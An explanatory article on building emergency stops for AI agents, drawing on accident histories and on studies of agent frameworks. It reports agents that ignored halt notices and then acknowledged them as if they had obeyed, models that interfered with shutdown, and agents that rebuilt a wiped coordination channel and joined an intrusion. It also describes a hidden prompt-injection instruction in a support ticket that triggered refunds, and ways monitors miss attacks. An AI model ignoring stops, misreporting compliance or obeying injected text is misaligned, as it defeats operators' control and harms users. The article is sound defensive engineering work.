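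Stranded robotaxis had blocked San Francisco's streets and obstructed emergency crews, and Koopman suspects that the resulting criticism influenced the decision to make cars pull over by default. The investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator describes this incident as the company's first pedestrian injury in over five million miles of driving. Pulling over may well have been the better choice after most of the earlier minor collisions.

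Koopman recommends waiting briefly for remote staff before moving a car that has hit something, even if it blocks the road. Cruise later recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The company wrote in its description of the defect, published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, that the car might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary".

### Stops that work in only some states

Each of these measures would have been safe in other circumstances. Lowering the rods would have slowed a reactor that already had enough of them partly inserted. Cutting the fuel would have been harmless on a train that the hand brakes could hold, and pulling over would have been sensible after a side impact. The operators and the firefighters acted without knowing which situation they were in, and the car's software acted without having correctly identified its own.

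Keeping a system out of states in which its stop does not work is more dependable than informing the operator about them. Chernobyl's automatic protection system did not include the reactivity margin, so nothing stopped the operators from withdrawing more rods than the shutdown could tolerate. Better information would have helped, and reactors of this type received a control-room display of the margin after the accident. But someone who presses a button in a hurry may not read a display, as happened with the vibration gauge at Kegworth. An agent's harness can enforce automatic limits before a step begins, for example by blocking a bulk deletion unless a recent backup exists.

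Another approach is to make the stop gentle enough to be tolerable in every likely state, as escalators do. Perez observes that pressing the button without cause can injure riders, because people standing on moving steps fall if the steps halt too suddenly. The European escalator standard, EN 115-1, therefore limits the deceleration to one metre per second squared. For an escalator moving at half a metre per second, it also requires a stopping distance of between 0.2 and 1 metre, which takes roughly one to four seconds. The minimum distance protects people who are standing, while the maximum limits how far the steps can pull anyone whose clothing is caught. A rider who presses the button doesn't have to work out which of these people is in more danger.

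### Robots that fall without power

A legged robot has to keep adjusting its balance, so a category 0 stop makes it collapse. The programming interface for Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot provides two levels of stop. One cuts power to the motors immediately. The other has the robot prepare, normally by sitting down, before cutting power. The remote stop also has to keep sending signals to the robot, which stops by itself if the signals cease.

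Having a robot sit down when stopped works well on a flat floor, less well on stairs, and not at all if someone is underneath. Two-legged robots are harder to stop safely because they are taller and have a narrower base. If a worker presses stop because a 60-kilogram humanoid has come too close, cutting its power may make it fall on them. Keeping the power on leaves the worker beside a machine that may be malfunctioning, and whose balance depends on the computers that may have caused the problem.

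Established standards for industrial robots deal mainly with machines that stay upright when switched off. In 2025 an ISO working group was drafting ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. Until it is adopted, manufacturers have to justify their choices under more general rules, such as the exception in IEC 60204-1 for machines that are more dangerous without power. For now, the usual precaution is to keep people away from these robots, which makes a fall much less dangerous.

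### Safe states for common agent actions

Stopping a software agent partway through an action can often cause problems, just as a sudden stop can make a robot fall over. The table compares the effects of cutting an action off immediately with those of having the harness let the current step finish. The last column gives a default for an operator who doesn't know which step the agent has reached.

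| Action | Immediate halt | Finishing the current step | Safer default |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edit | May leave a file with its second half missing | Leaves a complete file, possibly with wrong contents | Halt at once, if the harness writes to a copy and swaps it in only when complete |
| Database migration (changing how stored data is organised) | May leave some records in the old form and some in the new | Leaves consistent records, but may take hours | Halt at once and let the database discard the unfinished batch |
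| Payment | May leave the outcome unknown if the request has gone out | Completes one payment, possibly a wrong one | Send no new payments; wait briefly for answers on those already sent |
| Message | Keeps an unsent message from leaving; cannot recall a sent one | Sends the message, or the rest of a mailing list | Halt at once and hold everything unsent |
| Cloud deployment | May leave servers running different versions | Puts the new version everywhere, including any fault in it | Halt the rollout and keep users on the last version that worked |
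| Robot movement | May drop a load or make the robot fall | May continue towards a person | Brake to a stable posture within a fixed time, then cut the power |

For most of these actions, halting at once is the better default, but only if somebody has prepared for it. An unprepared deployment can end up split between old and new code, as Knight Capital's did. If the old version keeps running until the new one is ready, stopping halfway leaves users on the old version.

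The consequences of "finishing the current step" also depend on what the step is. For the refund agent, a step is one refund, so letting all four sub-agents finish costs at most 160 dollars. If the agent had a tool that refunded 5,000 customers in a single call, finishing the step would cost 200,000 dollars. Sometimes, as with Yue's inbox, the step in progress is what the operator is trying to stop.

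The accidents also suggest some less obvious ways in which an agent's stop could do harm:

- **The stop may begin by doing more of the work.** Many server programs "drain" when they shut down, which means that they finish the tasks they have already accepted. That is good manners in a web server. But if the faulty refund agent had 200 refunds in its queue, draining would pay out another 8,000 dollars over almost seven minutes, all after the operator had pressed stop. An emergency stop should freeze the queue first.
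- **The agent may have been holding something in place.** Consider an agent that adds servers to a website when traffic rises. After a stop at midnight, the site works perfectly until the morning rush, and then it fails. As at Lac-Mégantic, the harm arrives when people have stopped looking. Such an agent needs a simple fallback, such as a fixed number of servers large enough for the busiest hour.
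- **The tidying up may be based on a misunderstanding.** It is tempting to give the model a last turn in which to put things in order. But the model would have to judge what had just gone wrong, and the operator may have pressed stop because its judgement was already faulty. Cruise's car had a tidy plan based on a wrong picture of the collision. Any clean-up during an emergency stop should be a short, fixed routine that people have written and tested beforehand.

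### A half-finished database migration

Suppose the shop stores the prices of its million past orders in dollars and wants to store them in cents. It asks an agent to make the change, and the agent writes a program that goes through the table and multiplies each price by 100. The program processes 50,000 orders a minute, so the job should take 20 minutes. After eight minutes, an operator sees something strange on the shop's website and presses stop.

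If the program has been saving each change as it goes, 400,000 orders are now in cents and 600,000 are still in dollars. A 40-dollar order appears as 4,000 in one part of the table and as 40 in the other. The shop's software still reads every figure as dollars, so the refund agent could pay a customer 4,000 dollars for a 40-dollar order. Nobody can correct the table from the figures alone, because an entry of 4,000 could also be a real 4,000-dollar order. Running the program again from the beginning would multiply the first 400,000 prices by 100 a second time.

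A partial solution is to use a database transaction, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. If the agent runs the entire conversion as one transaction and someone stops it after eight minutes, the database discards all 400,000 changes, and every price is in dollars again. This is enough for a small table, but with a million orders, the transaction may block other updates to the same records for up to 20 minutes, and discarding the changes can take minutes. Some databases, including MySQL, also save changes to a table's structure immediately, so a transaction cannot reverse those.

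Database engineers often use a slower method that leaves the old data alone until the new data is ready:

1. Add an empty column for prices in cents. The existing software ignores it.
2. Change the software so that it writes the price of every new order in both columns, while still reading the dollar column.
3. Fill in the cents for the old orders in batches of 1,000, with a separate transaction for each batch. At the same speed as before, a batch takes 1.2 seconds.
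4. Check that the two columns agree for every order, then change one setting so that the software reads the cents.
5. Some days later, delete the dollar column as a separate job that a person has to approve.

Now the operator can press stop after eight minutes and go home. The database discards at most one unfinished batch, and the shop's software is still reading the unchanged dollar column. Whoever resumes the work doesn't need to know where it stopped, because recalculating the cents from the same dollars gives the same result. Only the last step destroys any data, and the shop takes it after the new column has been in use for days.

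This method needs more storage and more steps, and the software has to maintain both columns for a while. An agent told only to convert the prices may well choose the quick way. The harness can prevent that by refusing any command that would change more than 1,000 records at once, unless a person has approved it.

### Cutting a step or limiting it

The migration suggests that, in general, designers should make each step of an agent's work interruptible at any moment. Where that is impossible, they should limit how long the step may take to finish.

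Steps can often be made safe to interrupt by splitting them into smaller ones, or by having the agent work on a copy that replaces the original only when it is complete. But some steps can't be made safe this way. A payment request that has already gone out may succeed even if the harness cancels the call, and a robot arm holding a heavy part over a workbench has to put it down somewhere. For these steps, the harness should follow the pattern of a category 1 stop. It blocks every new action as soon as the operator presses the button, gives the current action a fixed time to finish, and cuts it off if it is still running after that. It also records any step it cuts off so that a person can check the result.

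A five-second limit would cost nothing extra for the refund agent, because the four refunds in progress have already left the shop and no others can follow them. The original price conversion would have needed another 12 minutes to reach a clean end. No emergency stop can wait that long, so the shop would have to redesign the job before letting an agent run it.

If the current step does harm while it finishes, the designer can estimate the longest the agent should wait before cutting it off. If the step causes *h* dollars of harm per second, and cutting it off would leave *D* dollars of repairs, then waiting longer than *D/h* seconds costs more than cutting it off at once. Suppose an agent is sending a mailing with the wrong prices at ten emails a second, and each email costs the shop a dollar to put right. If cutting the mailing off means paying someone 50 dollars to work out who received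 it, the agent should wait no more than five seconds.

Both figures will be rough. The designer should assume that the step in progress is harmful, even though it usually won't be, because the operator pressed an emergency stop and nobody will have had time to find out which step caused the alarm.

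## Placing the stop where the agent cannot ignore it

A time limit on the agent's last step works only if something enforces it. A designer can put the stop in a message to the model or in the harness, operating system, credentials, network or power supply. The choice affects how quickly the stop acts and how much else it halts. Only the message depends on the model following it, and Summer Yue tried that first when OpenClaw was deleting her email.

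### Asking a running agent to stop

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, measured how often agents obey such a message. Each agent had to log in to a server, check its disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, and write a summary. After its first or second command, it received a notice that someone had halted the operation, with instructions to issue no further commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator. In half the trials, the notice appeared at the end of a command's output, where a server could put it, and in the other half it arrived as a message in the conversation, much as an operator's typed order would.

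The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. None of the 40 that received the notice stopped. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the job.

The position of the notice affected only whether the agents mentioned it. None of the 20 that received it in command output mentioned it in their final message, while all 20 that received it in the conversation did. Those 20 typically finished the checks, wrote the summary and then reported that somebody had asked them to halt, sometimes with an apology. An operator who sees an agent acknowledge a stop message may reasonably think that it has obeyed, but none of these 20 agents did.

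Munirathinam then repeated the command-output version with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which stopped in 16 of 20 trials (80 percent) and mentioned the notice in 19. GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. With so few trials, Gemini's true rate could be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent, but the gap between the two models is too large to be chance. Good behaviour in one situation also doesn't predict good behaviour in another. When a notice to stay out appeared at login, before the agents had begun any work, GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 trials and Gemini in only 11.

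A further experiment moved the stop into the harness, where a short program read the result of every tool call and ended the loop before the model's next turn if it found the halt notice. Across six models from four companies, the program stopped the agent in all 120 trials with a notice and never fired in 60 trials without one. When the same models had to obey the notice themselves, they stopped in 28 of 120 trials (23 percent), and Gemini accounted for 20 of those stops. Munirathinam acknowledges that the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. A program written to end the loop whenever it finds the notice will always do so when the notice is there, so the result confirms that the code works on a mock task.

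The paper is a preprint by a single author, the tasks were short, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The harness experiment included a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, but it stopped by itself in at most 5 of 20 trials. Models released since then may do better or worse. Some of the agents that carried on may have been finishing up, since they had only a step or two left. That does no harm when the remaining steps only read information, but if each step were a refund, 2.5 more would cost the shop 100 dollars.

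A model has good reason to ignore an order to halt that appears in a tool's output, because anyone who can write a web page or an email that the agent will read could put one there. A harness that scans tool results for a stop phrase has the same weakness, and it may also stop by accident. Munirathinam had to discard an early scoring program that looked for the word "recuse" because the test account's name contained that word. An emergency stop should therefore reach the harness through a channel separate from the text the agent reads, such as a button that sets a flag.

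In other tests, some models have interfered with shutdown so they could finish a task, which is another reason to put the stop where models cannot tamper with it.

### Where else a stop can act

The table compares the six places. The speeds are rough estimates, since they depend on how the operator has set up each system.

| Where the stop acts | Speed | What it reaches | What it may leave running | What else it breaks |
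|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message to the model | At the model's next turn, if it obeys | One conversation | The current tool call, and everything else if the model carries on | Nothing |
| Harness loop | Before the next tool call, usually within a second | Every action that passes through this harness | Tool calls in flight, background programs, sub-agents it does not track | The unfinished task |
| Operating-system process | Almost at once | The harness and any programs killed with it | Jobs handed to other machines, programs that have detached themselves | Anything those programs had not saved |
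| Credentials | From the next request to an hour or more | Every copy of the agent that uses them, on any machine | Work on the agent's own machine, requests already accepted | Everything else that shares the credentials |
| Network | Seconds | All traffic that passes the cut | Local work, such as deleting files | Monitoring and remote control of the machine |
| Power | At once for a machine within reach, longer for a rented one | Everything on that machine | Anything on other machines | Every other program there, and unsaved data |

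The harness is usually the best place to start, because it can refuse one agent's next action without affecting anything else. But if the harness checks for a stop only between tool calls, a call that never returns will block the check, so the check needs to run separately. Coding agents often run on the same machine and under the same user account as their harness, so they can edit its files or end the program that monitors them. The stop should therefore run under an account that the agent can't use.

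Killing the process stops a harness that has frozen. On Linux and macOS, a program can clean up before closing when it receives a terminate signal, or ignore the signal, but it cannot ignore a kill signal. An emergency stop can begin with the terminate signal, but it must send the kill signal after a fixed time. Programs that the harness started may keep running after it is killed. Running the agent in a container, a closed-off part of the system, lets the operating system kill everything inside together. The agent may still come back a few seconds later, because many servers automatically restart any program that stops.

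Cutting the network protects everything beyond the machine, even if nobody can halt the agent. Many firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so the cut has to end existing ones too. The cut can also lock out the operator, leaving them unable to kill anything running on the machine. A gateway, which is a server that passes on or refuses each request from the agent, can refuse them all while the machine stays reachable. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends gateways because they let staff watch for sudden jumps in calls and unusually large downloads.

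Pulling the plug is the surest way to stop one machine, but an agent may run on several. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* makes this point about the most capable AI systems, which run across many computers. It can also apply to a modest agent, such as the shop's refund agent, which might run on a rented server in another country, with its sub-agents on three more.

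Stops that act further from the agent tend to shut down more besides the agent. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, according to Perez, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A shop whose agents, website and staff all share one account would face a similar choice in an emergency. To stop the refund agent without closing its website, the shop must separate the two beforehand.

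### Why a revoked credential may go on working

Revoking credentials affects the agent wherever it is running, including copies that everyone has forgotten. But the effect may be delayed.

Many services give the agent an access token after it signs in. This short piece of data identifies the agent, lists what it may do and states when the token expires. The issuer signs the token, and the payment service checks the signature and expiry time on each request. The payment service usually does not check with the issuer that the token is still valid, because doing so would slow down every request and block all of them whenever the issuer was unavailable. So when an operator revokes the agent's access, the issuer stops providing new tokens, but the payment service keeps accepting the old one until it expires.

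If the tokens last an hour, the faulty refund agent could pay out as much as 72,000 dollars after the operator revokes its access. If the operator presses stop at a random moment in the token's life, the average is 36,000 dollars. With five-minute tokens, the maximum falls to 6,000 dollars.

The payment service could close this gap by checking with the issuer on every request or by keeping a list of cancelled tokens. The shop can close it without the payment service's help by keeping the token in the gateway and never giving it to the agent. The gateway adds the token to each request it lets through, so the operator can end the agent's access at once by having the gateway refuse its requests.

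Revoking a credential also locks out everyone else who uses it, including the owner if the agent borrows the owner's login. Sherlock recommends giving each agent its own identity, separate from that of the person who launched it, with permissions limited to its task. Those permissions should not include creating new credentials, since the new ones would still work after the original was revoked.

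### The brakes on the Glória funicular

Several ways to stop an agent may all depend on the same part. The Glória funicular in Lisbon had three ways of applying its main brake, but on 3 September 2025 that brake could not hold the car.

The funicular had two cabins of about 14 tonnes each on a steep street. A cable joined them over a large wheel at the top, so each cabin balanced the other. GPIAAF's *Nota Informativa Abertura de Investigação* (2025), the first account by Portugal's office for investigating aircraft and railway accidents, describes how the cabins were meant to brake if they lost the cable. A mechanism on each cabin would detect the loss of tension and apply the air brake at full force. A device at the wheel would also cut the electricity, which would again apply the air brake. The brakeman in each cabin could apply the air brake himself, and he also had a hand brake.

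The cable came away from the upper cabin about six metres into the journey. The device at the wheel worked as designed, and the brakeman quickly applied both brakes, but the cabin kept accelerating. It left the rails on a bend after about 170 metres and struck a building, killing 16 people. Portugal Resident's *Not fit to take passengers*, which summarises the investigators' preliminary report of October 2025, puts the first impact at 41 to 49 kilometres per hour, 20 seconds after the cabin began to move.

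GPIAAF found that the brakes were too weak to hold the moving cabins unless the cable was balancing their weight, so they gave no protection if the cable failed. Ordinary use would not have revealed this, because the cable balanced the cabins on every normal trip. The funicular had made 53 trips that day, and that morning's inspection had found nothing wrong with the brakes. Portugal Resident reports that, according to the newspaper *Correio da Manhã*, nobody seemed able to remember any test of the emergency brake.

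Accounts of the air brake conflict. DW reports that cutting the electricity disabled the air brake and left only the hand brake, whereas GPIAAF's first account states that losing electricity applies the air brake. On either account, losing the cable also took away something the brake needed. Sol's *Relatório final sobre acidente do ascensor da Glória só deverá ser conhecido* (2026) reports that the investigators have since hired specialists to study the electrical circuit and expect to publish their final report towards the end of March 2027.

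Duplicates may not help if they share a mistake. Diário de Notícias' *Funiculares de Lisboa. Relatórios de auditoria externa confirmam desconformidades nos cabos* (2026) reports that, after the accident, auditors found three other Lisbon lifts that also had cables of a type the relevant standard did not allow. The auditors still judged the attachments on one of these lifts, Santa Justa, to be secure, and noted that 12 cables carried it. Extra cables protect against one breaking, but not against someone ordering the wrong type for all 12. A second copy of a harness would likewise contain any bug in the first.

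An agent's stop control can depend on the agent in ways that are easy to overlook. The button may send its command through the same queue a runaway agent has filled with tasks. The control page may run on the server the agent has overloaded, or sign in with the credential the operator has just revoked. To find these dependencies, a designer can list everything each stop needs to work, including servers, accounts, connections and people with passwords, and then cross out whatever the agent can change or the same fault could disable. If a stop can't work with what remains, it needs another route.

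### Permission that runs out

The refund agent's five-second permit works like the dead-man's switch on a train, a handle or pedal that the driver has to keep holding down. If the driver lets go, the train brakes.

Cloud services already offer credentials that expire after a set time, and Sherlock recommends them to IT Brew's readers. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed applying the same idea to AI chips, which would run only with a valid licence. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist, but that the think tank considers them too easy for a sophisticated attacker to get around.

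The gateway or the payment service should check expiry against its own clock and refuse any request that arrives too late. If the harness checks expiry instead, a frozen clock or an edited file could let the agent carry on past the deadline.

The designer also has to decide what renews the permission. Automatic renewal shows that a program is running and that the connection works, but not that anyone is watching. Requiring a person to press a key every few minutes doesn't reliably show this either, because people soon press it without looking. For the refund agent, I expect automatic renewal to work better, with a button that stops the renewal.

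How long the permission should last depends largely on the consequences of a needless stop. Five seconds suits the shop if a needless stop causes only a short wait. But suppose someone has to check the agent before each restart, which costs 20 dollars. Suppose also that each year the network has 600 interruptions longer than five seconds, of which 60 last longer than 30 seconds, 12 longer than two minutes and 2 longer than ten minutes. Finally, suppose that once a year the agent goes wrong, the operator presses stop and the command gets lost, so only the expiry halts the refunds. These figures are invented, but a real shop could take most of them from its logs.

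| Permission lasts | Needless stops a year | Cost of checking them | Most the faulty agent pays out before expiry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | $12,000 | $100 | $12,100 |
| 30 seconds | 60 | $1,200 | $600 | $1,800 |
| 2 minutes | 12 | $240 | $2,400 | $2,640 |
| 10 minutes | 2 | $40 | $12,000 | $12,040 |

Of these four, 30 seconds is the cheapest, but the best choice depends on the agent. If a fault cost 2,000 dollars a second instead of 20, five seconds would be best despite its 600 needless stops. Five seconds would also be best if the agent could safely resume by itself after a network failure, because needless stops would then cost almost nothing.

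Renewals should come well before the permission expires, so that one lost message does not halt the agent. If a 30-second permission is renewed every ten seconds, it lasts another 20 to 30 seconds after renewals stop. If the gateway has received the stop command, it will start refusing the agent's requests long before the permission expires.

### Combining the layers in one button

An operator in a hurry shouldn't have to choose between a process and a credential. One press can use several layers, and for the refund agent the sequence might be:

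1. The gateway immediately refuses new requests from all four sub-agents, and the program that renews their permission stops renewing it.
2. The harness starts no new tool calls and gives the refunds already in progress five seconds to finish.
3. At five seconds, the operating system kills the container, and a setting prevents the server from restarting it.
4. The issuer revokes the agent's credentials, which stay revoked until a person resets the stop.

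Each step should start at its set time whether or not the previous one has succeeded. If step 3 waited for the harness to confirm that it had finished, a frozen harness would block the step meant to deal with it. Isolating or switching off the whole machine can be a last resort, because that might also take down the shop's website or the monitoring that shows whether the agent is still acting.

### Stop products launched in 2026

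Security and software companies began selling ready-made stops for agents in 2026. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* describes a product that ends an agent where it is running, blocks it from launching again and cuts its access to the company's network. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs. According to Axios, its operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account. MuleSoft claims the stop works even if the agent tries to evade it. IT Brew reports that Nvidia's Sentry, launched in September, works at the hardware level and is designed to isolate agents that go outside their limits.

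Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, told Cybernews that "the hard part isn't stopping an agent – it's knowing which one to stop". Tests of Anthropic's automated monitoring partly support this. In ten attempts to detect 40 specially designed simulated attacks, the monitoring never caught half of them and caught only 8 every time, according to Axios.

A button that stops a whole group of agents, like the one for all four refund sub-agents, partly avoids the problem. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises companies to list all their agents and divide them into small groups they can control locally, according to IT Brew. The shop would need to do this before an emergency and decide which group the button stops by default. A menu offering a request, a session, an agent or the whole account is better kept for the investigation afterwards.

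Since the Hugging Face intrusion, Axios reports, OpenAI staff have had 30 minutes to investigate when an AI monitor alerts them to apparently dangerous behaviour. If they haven't established by then that the alarm is false, they must pause the activity. Knight Capital's staff, by contrast, kept the router trading while they looked for the cause. But a 30-minute limit would still let the faulty refund agent pay out as much as 36,000 dollars, so the shop should pause it as soon as the alarm sounds and investigate afterwards.

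## Stopping work that is already under way

Even when a stop reaches the harness at once, the agent's earlier requests may go on taking effect. The loop only asks for actions, and other programs carry many of them out. Suppose an operator halts the refund agent's loop after an hour's work. Money or messages could still leave the shop in several ways:

- The model may have asked for several actions in one reply. If the harness runs them side by side, ending one leaves the others going.
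- The harness may have passed a slow request to a worker thread, a strand of the program that runs alongside the main one. Cancelling the request often ends only the harness's wait for an answer, and the thread goes on to send the refund.
- A sub-agent may have started a sub-agent of its own on another machine.
- Refunds may be waiting in a queue, and the program that empties the queue may have no connection to the stop.
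- The agent may have scheduled a batch of refunds for midnight, which the server's clock will start whether or not the agent is running.
- The payment service may have accepted a request that it has not yet completed.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a shutdown that only appears complete. An agent has left a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. The operator's software requests cancellation, gets a successful reply, revokes the agent's token, and sees its process exit. All three observations are correct, but a worker on another machine can still pick up the message and complete the reservation.

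The common standards for connecting agents treat cancellation as a request. Under the Model Context Protocol, which links agents to tools, a program that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work", according to a survey in *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026). A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, provides only for an attempt to cancel. This is reasonable, because no protocol can recall a payment that has gone through.

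Stopping the agent that made a mistake may also come too late if other agents have already read its output. Zhan and colleagues tested this with a smart-home service in which a planning agent wrote a device schedule with one wrong entry, and an assistant that read the schedule began sending wrong commands to a lamp. An alarm flagged the faulty schedule 15 seconds after the assistant started work. With no intervention, 13 more wrong commands reached the lamp, and blocking the schedule did not change that number. Blocking every device protected the lamp but also stopped an unrelated agent that was working properly. In a wider set of workflows, the agents had issued only 1 of the 76 preventable actions when the alarm went off, so clearing the queues would have achieved little. The other 75 came from work that had not started yet.

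The Hugging Face intrusion in July had a similar history. According to Zhan and colleagues, OpenAI's agents had been using a shared software repository as a message board. Halting the experiments and wiping the repository did not end this, because newly started agents built another board within two days. About 700 of them then joined the attack.

Careful developers can get this wrong too. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) sets out 30 design decisions with a checklist for testing them. The central rule of one item is that no new tool call or model request starts after a stop. Joshi's own harness had passed tests of that rule but failed the item as a whole.

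### Stop controls in six agent frameworks

Most developers don't write a harness from nothing. They use an agent framework, a ready-made set of parts that usually includes ways to pause for approval, cancel a run and set a time limit. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether these controls hold back actions in six widely used frameworks. Khan sums up what an operator would expect in four clauses, which together make up a "barrier contract":

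1. While a run waits for a person's approval, none of the actions that the approval is meant to control takes effect.
2. An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
3. When a run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
4. After the software reports that it has cancelled or timed out a run, nothing more from that run takes effect.

Khan infers this from the names of the controls, the documentation and the advice given to developers. The frameworks' makers never promised it in a formal specification, and Khan leaves it to them to say whether each departure from it is a bug or a choice. The fourth clause matters most for an emergency stop.

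The main tests used no AI model. Each ran a very small workflow in the real framework, with an ordinary function standing in for the tool. The function added a line to a log when a real action would have become irreversible. Khan defined failure beforehand, so each test had a yes-or-no answer, and repeated the tests in at least three separate environments with the same results.

| Framework | Action running alongside an approval pause | Action in progress at cancellation | Action in progress at a timeout | Action completed before a pause, on resuming |
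|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Took effect | Took effect | Took effect | Happened twice |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Took effect | Took effect | Stopped | Happened once |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Took effect | Took effect | Took effect | Happened once |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Took effect | Took effect | Stopped, or the framework refused to set the timeout | Happened once |
| CrewAI | No approval step before actions | Took effect | Took effect, and the timeout was reported only afterwards | Not tested |
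| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Took effect | Took effect | Took effect | Happened twice |

All six let an action take effect after reporting a cancellation. In the five Python frameworks, the action was running on a worker thread. When Khan rewrote the same tool to hand back control while it waited, three of the Python frameworks cancelled it cleanly; the other two were not tested this way. The JavaScript version still let the action take effect, because JavaScript cannot interrupt that kind of task. An operator pressing cancel cannot know how a developer wrote each tool.

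The approval failure affected all five frameworks that ask before acting. Suppose the refund agent's model requests a refund and a confirmation email in the same reply. The framework holds the refund for approval but sends the email. If the operator rejects the refund, the customer has already been told that the money is on its way. The operator could not prevent this by reacting faster, because the framework sends the email before it asks for approval.

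Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph, which runs actions in rounds. All 577 actions in the same round as the approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later rounds did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval in the workflow. So LangGraph does stop, but only at the end of the round. A shop with four sub-agents working in parallel could therefore still issue four refunds.

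The timeout results show that frameworks can do better. OpenAI's framework doesn't allow a time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt, so a developer discovers the problem while building the agent. LangGraph for Python and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a whole run, so Khan had to impose one from outside, which makes their results less comparable.

One possible remedy is to use software built for long-running business processes. Khan tried Temporal, a well-known example. It did not repeat completed actions, but it allowed parallel actions during a pause and let an unresponsive tool finish after a cancellation. That tool stopped properly once Khan made it check in with Temporal as it worked. Long-running tools should check in anyway, though this cannot stop a single request that has already been sent.

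### How often live models trigger the leak

An action can take effect during an approval pause only if the model requests it together with something else. Khan gave four models three tasks that tended to produce such requests, including a clean-up and an account transfer, and ran each model 300 times through LangGraph. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, a consequential action took effect while the run was waiting for a decision. None did when the same runs sent every action through a separate program, the gate described below.

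GPT-4o leaked an action in 133 runs, Llama 3.3 70B in 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 26. DeepSeek's model never leaked because it never combined its requests. GPT-4o had similar results on two other frameworks, with 121 leaks in 300 runs on LlamaIndex and 143 in 300 on LangGraph.js.

The result depends partly on how Khan built the test. The workflow put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on another, so every combined request from a model caused a leak. The 215 leaks therefore measure how often these models combine requests in such a workflow. Putting the approval directly before the action is much safer, as the 363 actions in the random workflows show.

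On ordinary tasks the models mostly acted one step at a time. Khan recorded GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline customer service written by other researchers. None of the 71 replies containing a consequential action also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o wrote 52 of those replies and requested two consequential actions together in 9 of them, while Claude never did so.

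That habit offers little protection. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs made up of two independent actions, such as releasing software and telling the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Such jobs are common in τ-bench, where 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks need at least two consequential actions. An outsider can also cause the problem. In another test, a customer's support ticket contained a hidden instruction to issue a refund. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside other actions in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. In each of those cases, the refund would have gone out during the approval pause.

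Khan found 13 public reports of related failures, filed by users and developers of three frameworks. They include cancelled work that ran to completion, but none describes an action taking effect during an approval pause. Such actions may be rare, or people may not notice them.

### Serialise, leak or admit

From these results Khan argues that a framework has only three options when an approval and another action run in parallel.

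It can serialise, which means holding every other action until the person has decided. This is safe but slow. If one refund needs a supervisor's approval, the other three sub-agents must wait too.

It can leak, as the five frameworks do.

Alternatively, the system can let the parallel work continue but hold back each action that would affect the outside world until a gate releases it. The gate must keep its own record of what people have paused, rejected or cancelled, and must not depend on the schedule that runs the parallel work.

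The argument assumes that parallel actions take effect independently and that an approval pauses only its own branch. It holds up well under those assumptions, though Khan presents it as a map of the possible designs, not a formal impossibility proof. A framework's developers could build the gate into their own product, but Khan put it in a separate program because the failure is in the framework's scheduling, and because one gate can then serve a company that uses several frameworks.

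Khan's gate is called SoundGate. Before a tool acts, it sends the gate the name of its run and a name for the action, such as "refund for order 5512". The gate refuses the action if somebody has cancelled the run, if the gate has already released that action, or if a person has rejected it. Otherwise, it holds the action if it needs approval and releases it if it doesn't. The tool acts only after the gate releases the action. Adding this took 22 lines of Python, although a company would also have to find every tool that needs it. In a small trial on τ-bench, the gate released all 20 legitimate actions and added about a millisecond to each.

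The repair works only for actions that pass through the gate. A tool that a developer forgets to connect will act as before, and nobody will notice until an emergency. Khan addresses this by having the operating system block the tool's network access to everything except the gate, so a forgotten tool fails with an error the first time somebody uses it. Tools that act by changing files or passing data to another program on the same machine need further restrictions. The gate also can't recall an action once it has been released, or undo the first step of a two-step operation, such as reserving money on a card and then taking it.

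Khan, an independent researcher and the study's only author, defined the contract, wrote the tests and built the gate that passes them. The tests are small and run without paid access to a model, so other people can check them fairly easily. They cover particular mid-2026 versions of the frameworks, and the developers may since have fixed some of the failures.

### Refusing old work by its number

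The refund agent's combined stop already has a gateway that refuses all requests as soon as the operator presses the button. That is enough while the gateway stays closed, but when the shop reopens it to pay refunds again, an old worker thread or a forgotten queue may still hold refunds from the faulty run.

SoundGate deals with this by keeping a list of cancelled runs. Zhu and Wang use a number instead, which has the advantage that one change covers every run and sub-agent under the same authority. They call it an epoch, and engineers also call it a generation number. For the refund agent it would work like this:

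1. The gateway stores the agent's generation number, say 7. When a run starts, it receives that number, and everything the run creates inherits it, including sub-agents, queued refunds and scheduled jobs.
2. A sub-agent submits a refund marked 7. The gateway compares this with its stored number, finds that they match, and sends the refund to the payment service.
3. The operator presses stop. The gateway raises its number to 8 and saves the change to disk.
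4. A worker thread that was busy at that moment submits its refund, still marked 7. The gateway refuses it. It also refuses the queued refunds, and the batch scheduled for midnight when midnight comes.
5. Somebody inspects the agent and resets it. The new run receives the number 8 and can pay refunds.
6. A leftover refund from the first run turns up three weeks later, marked 7. The gateway still refuses it.

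A simple on-off switch would fail at the last step, because by then someone has switched it back on.

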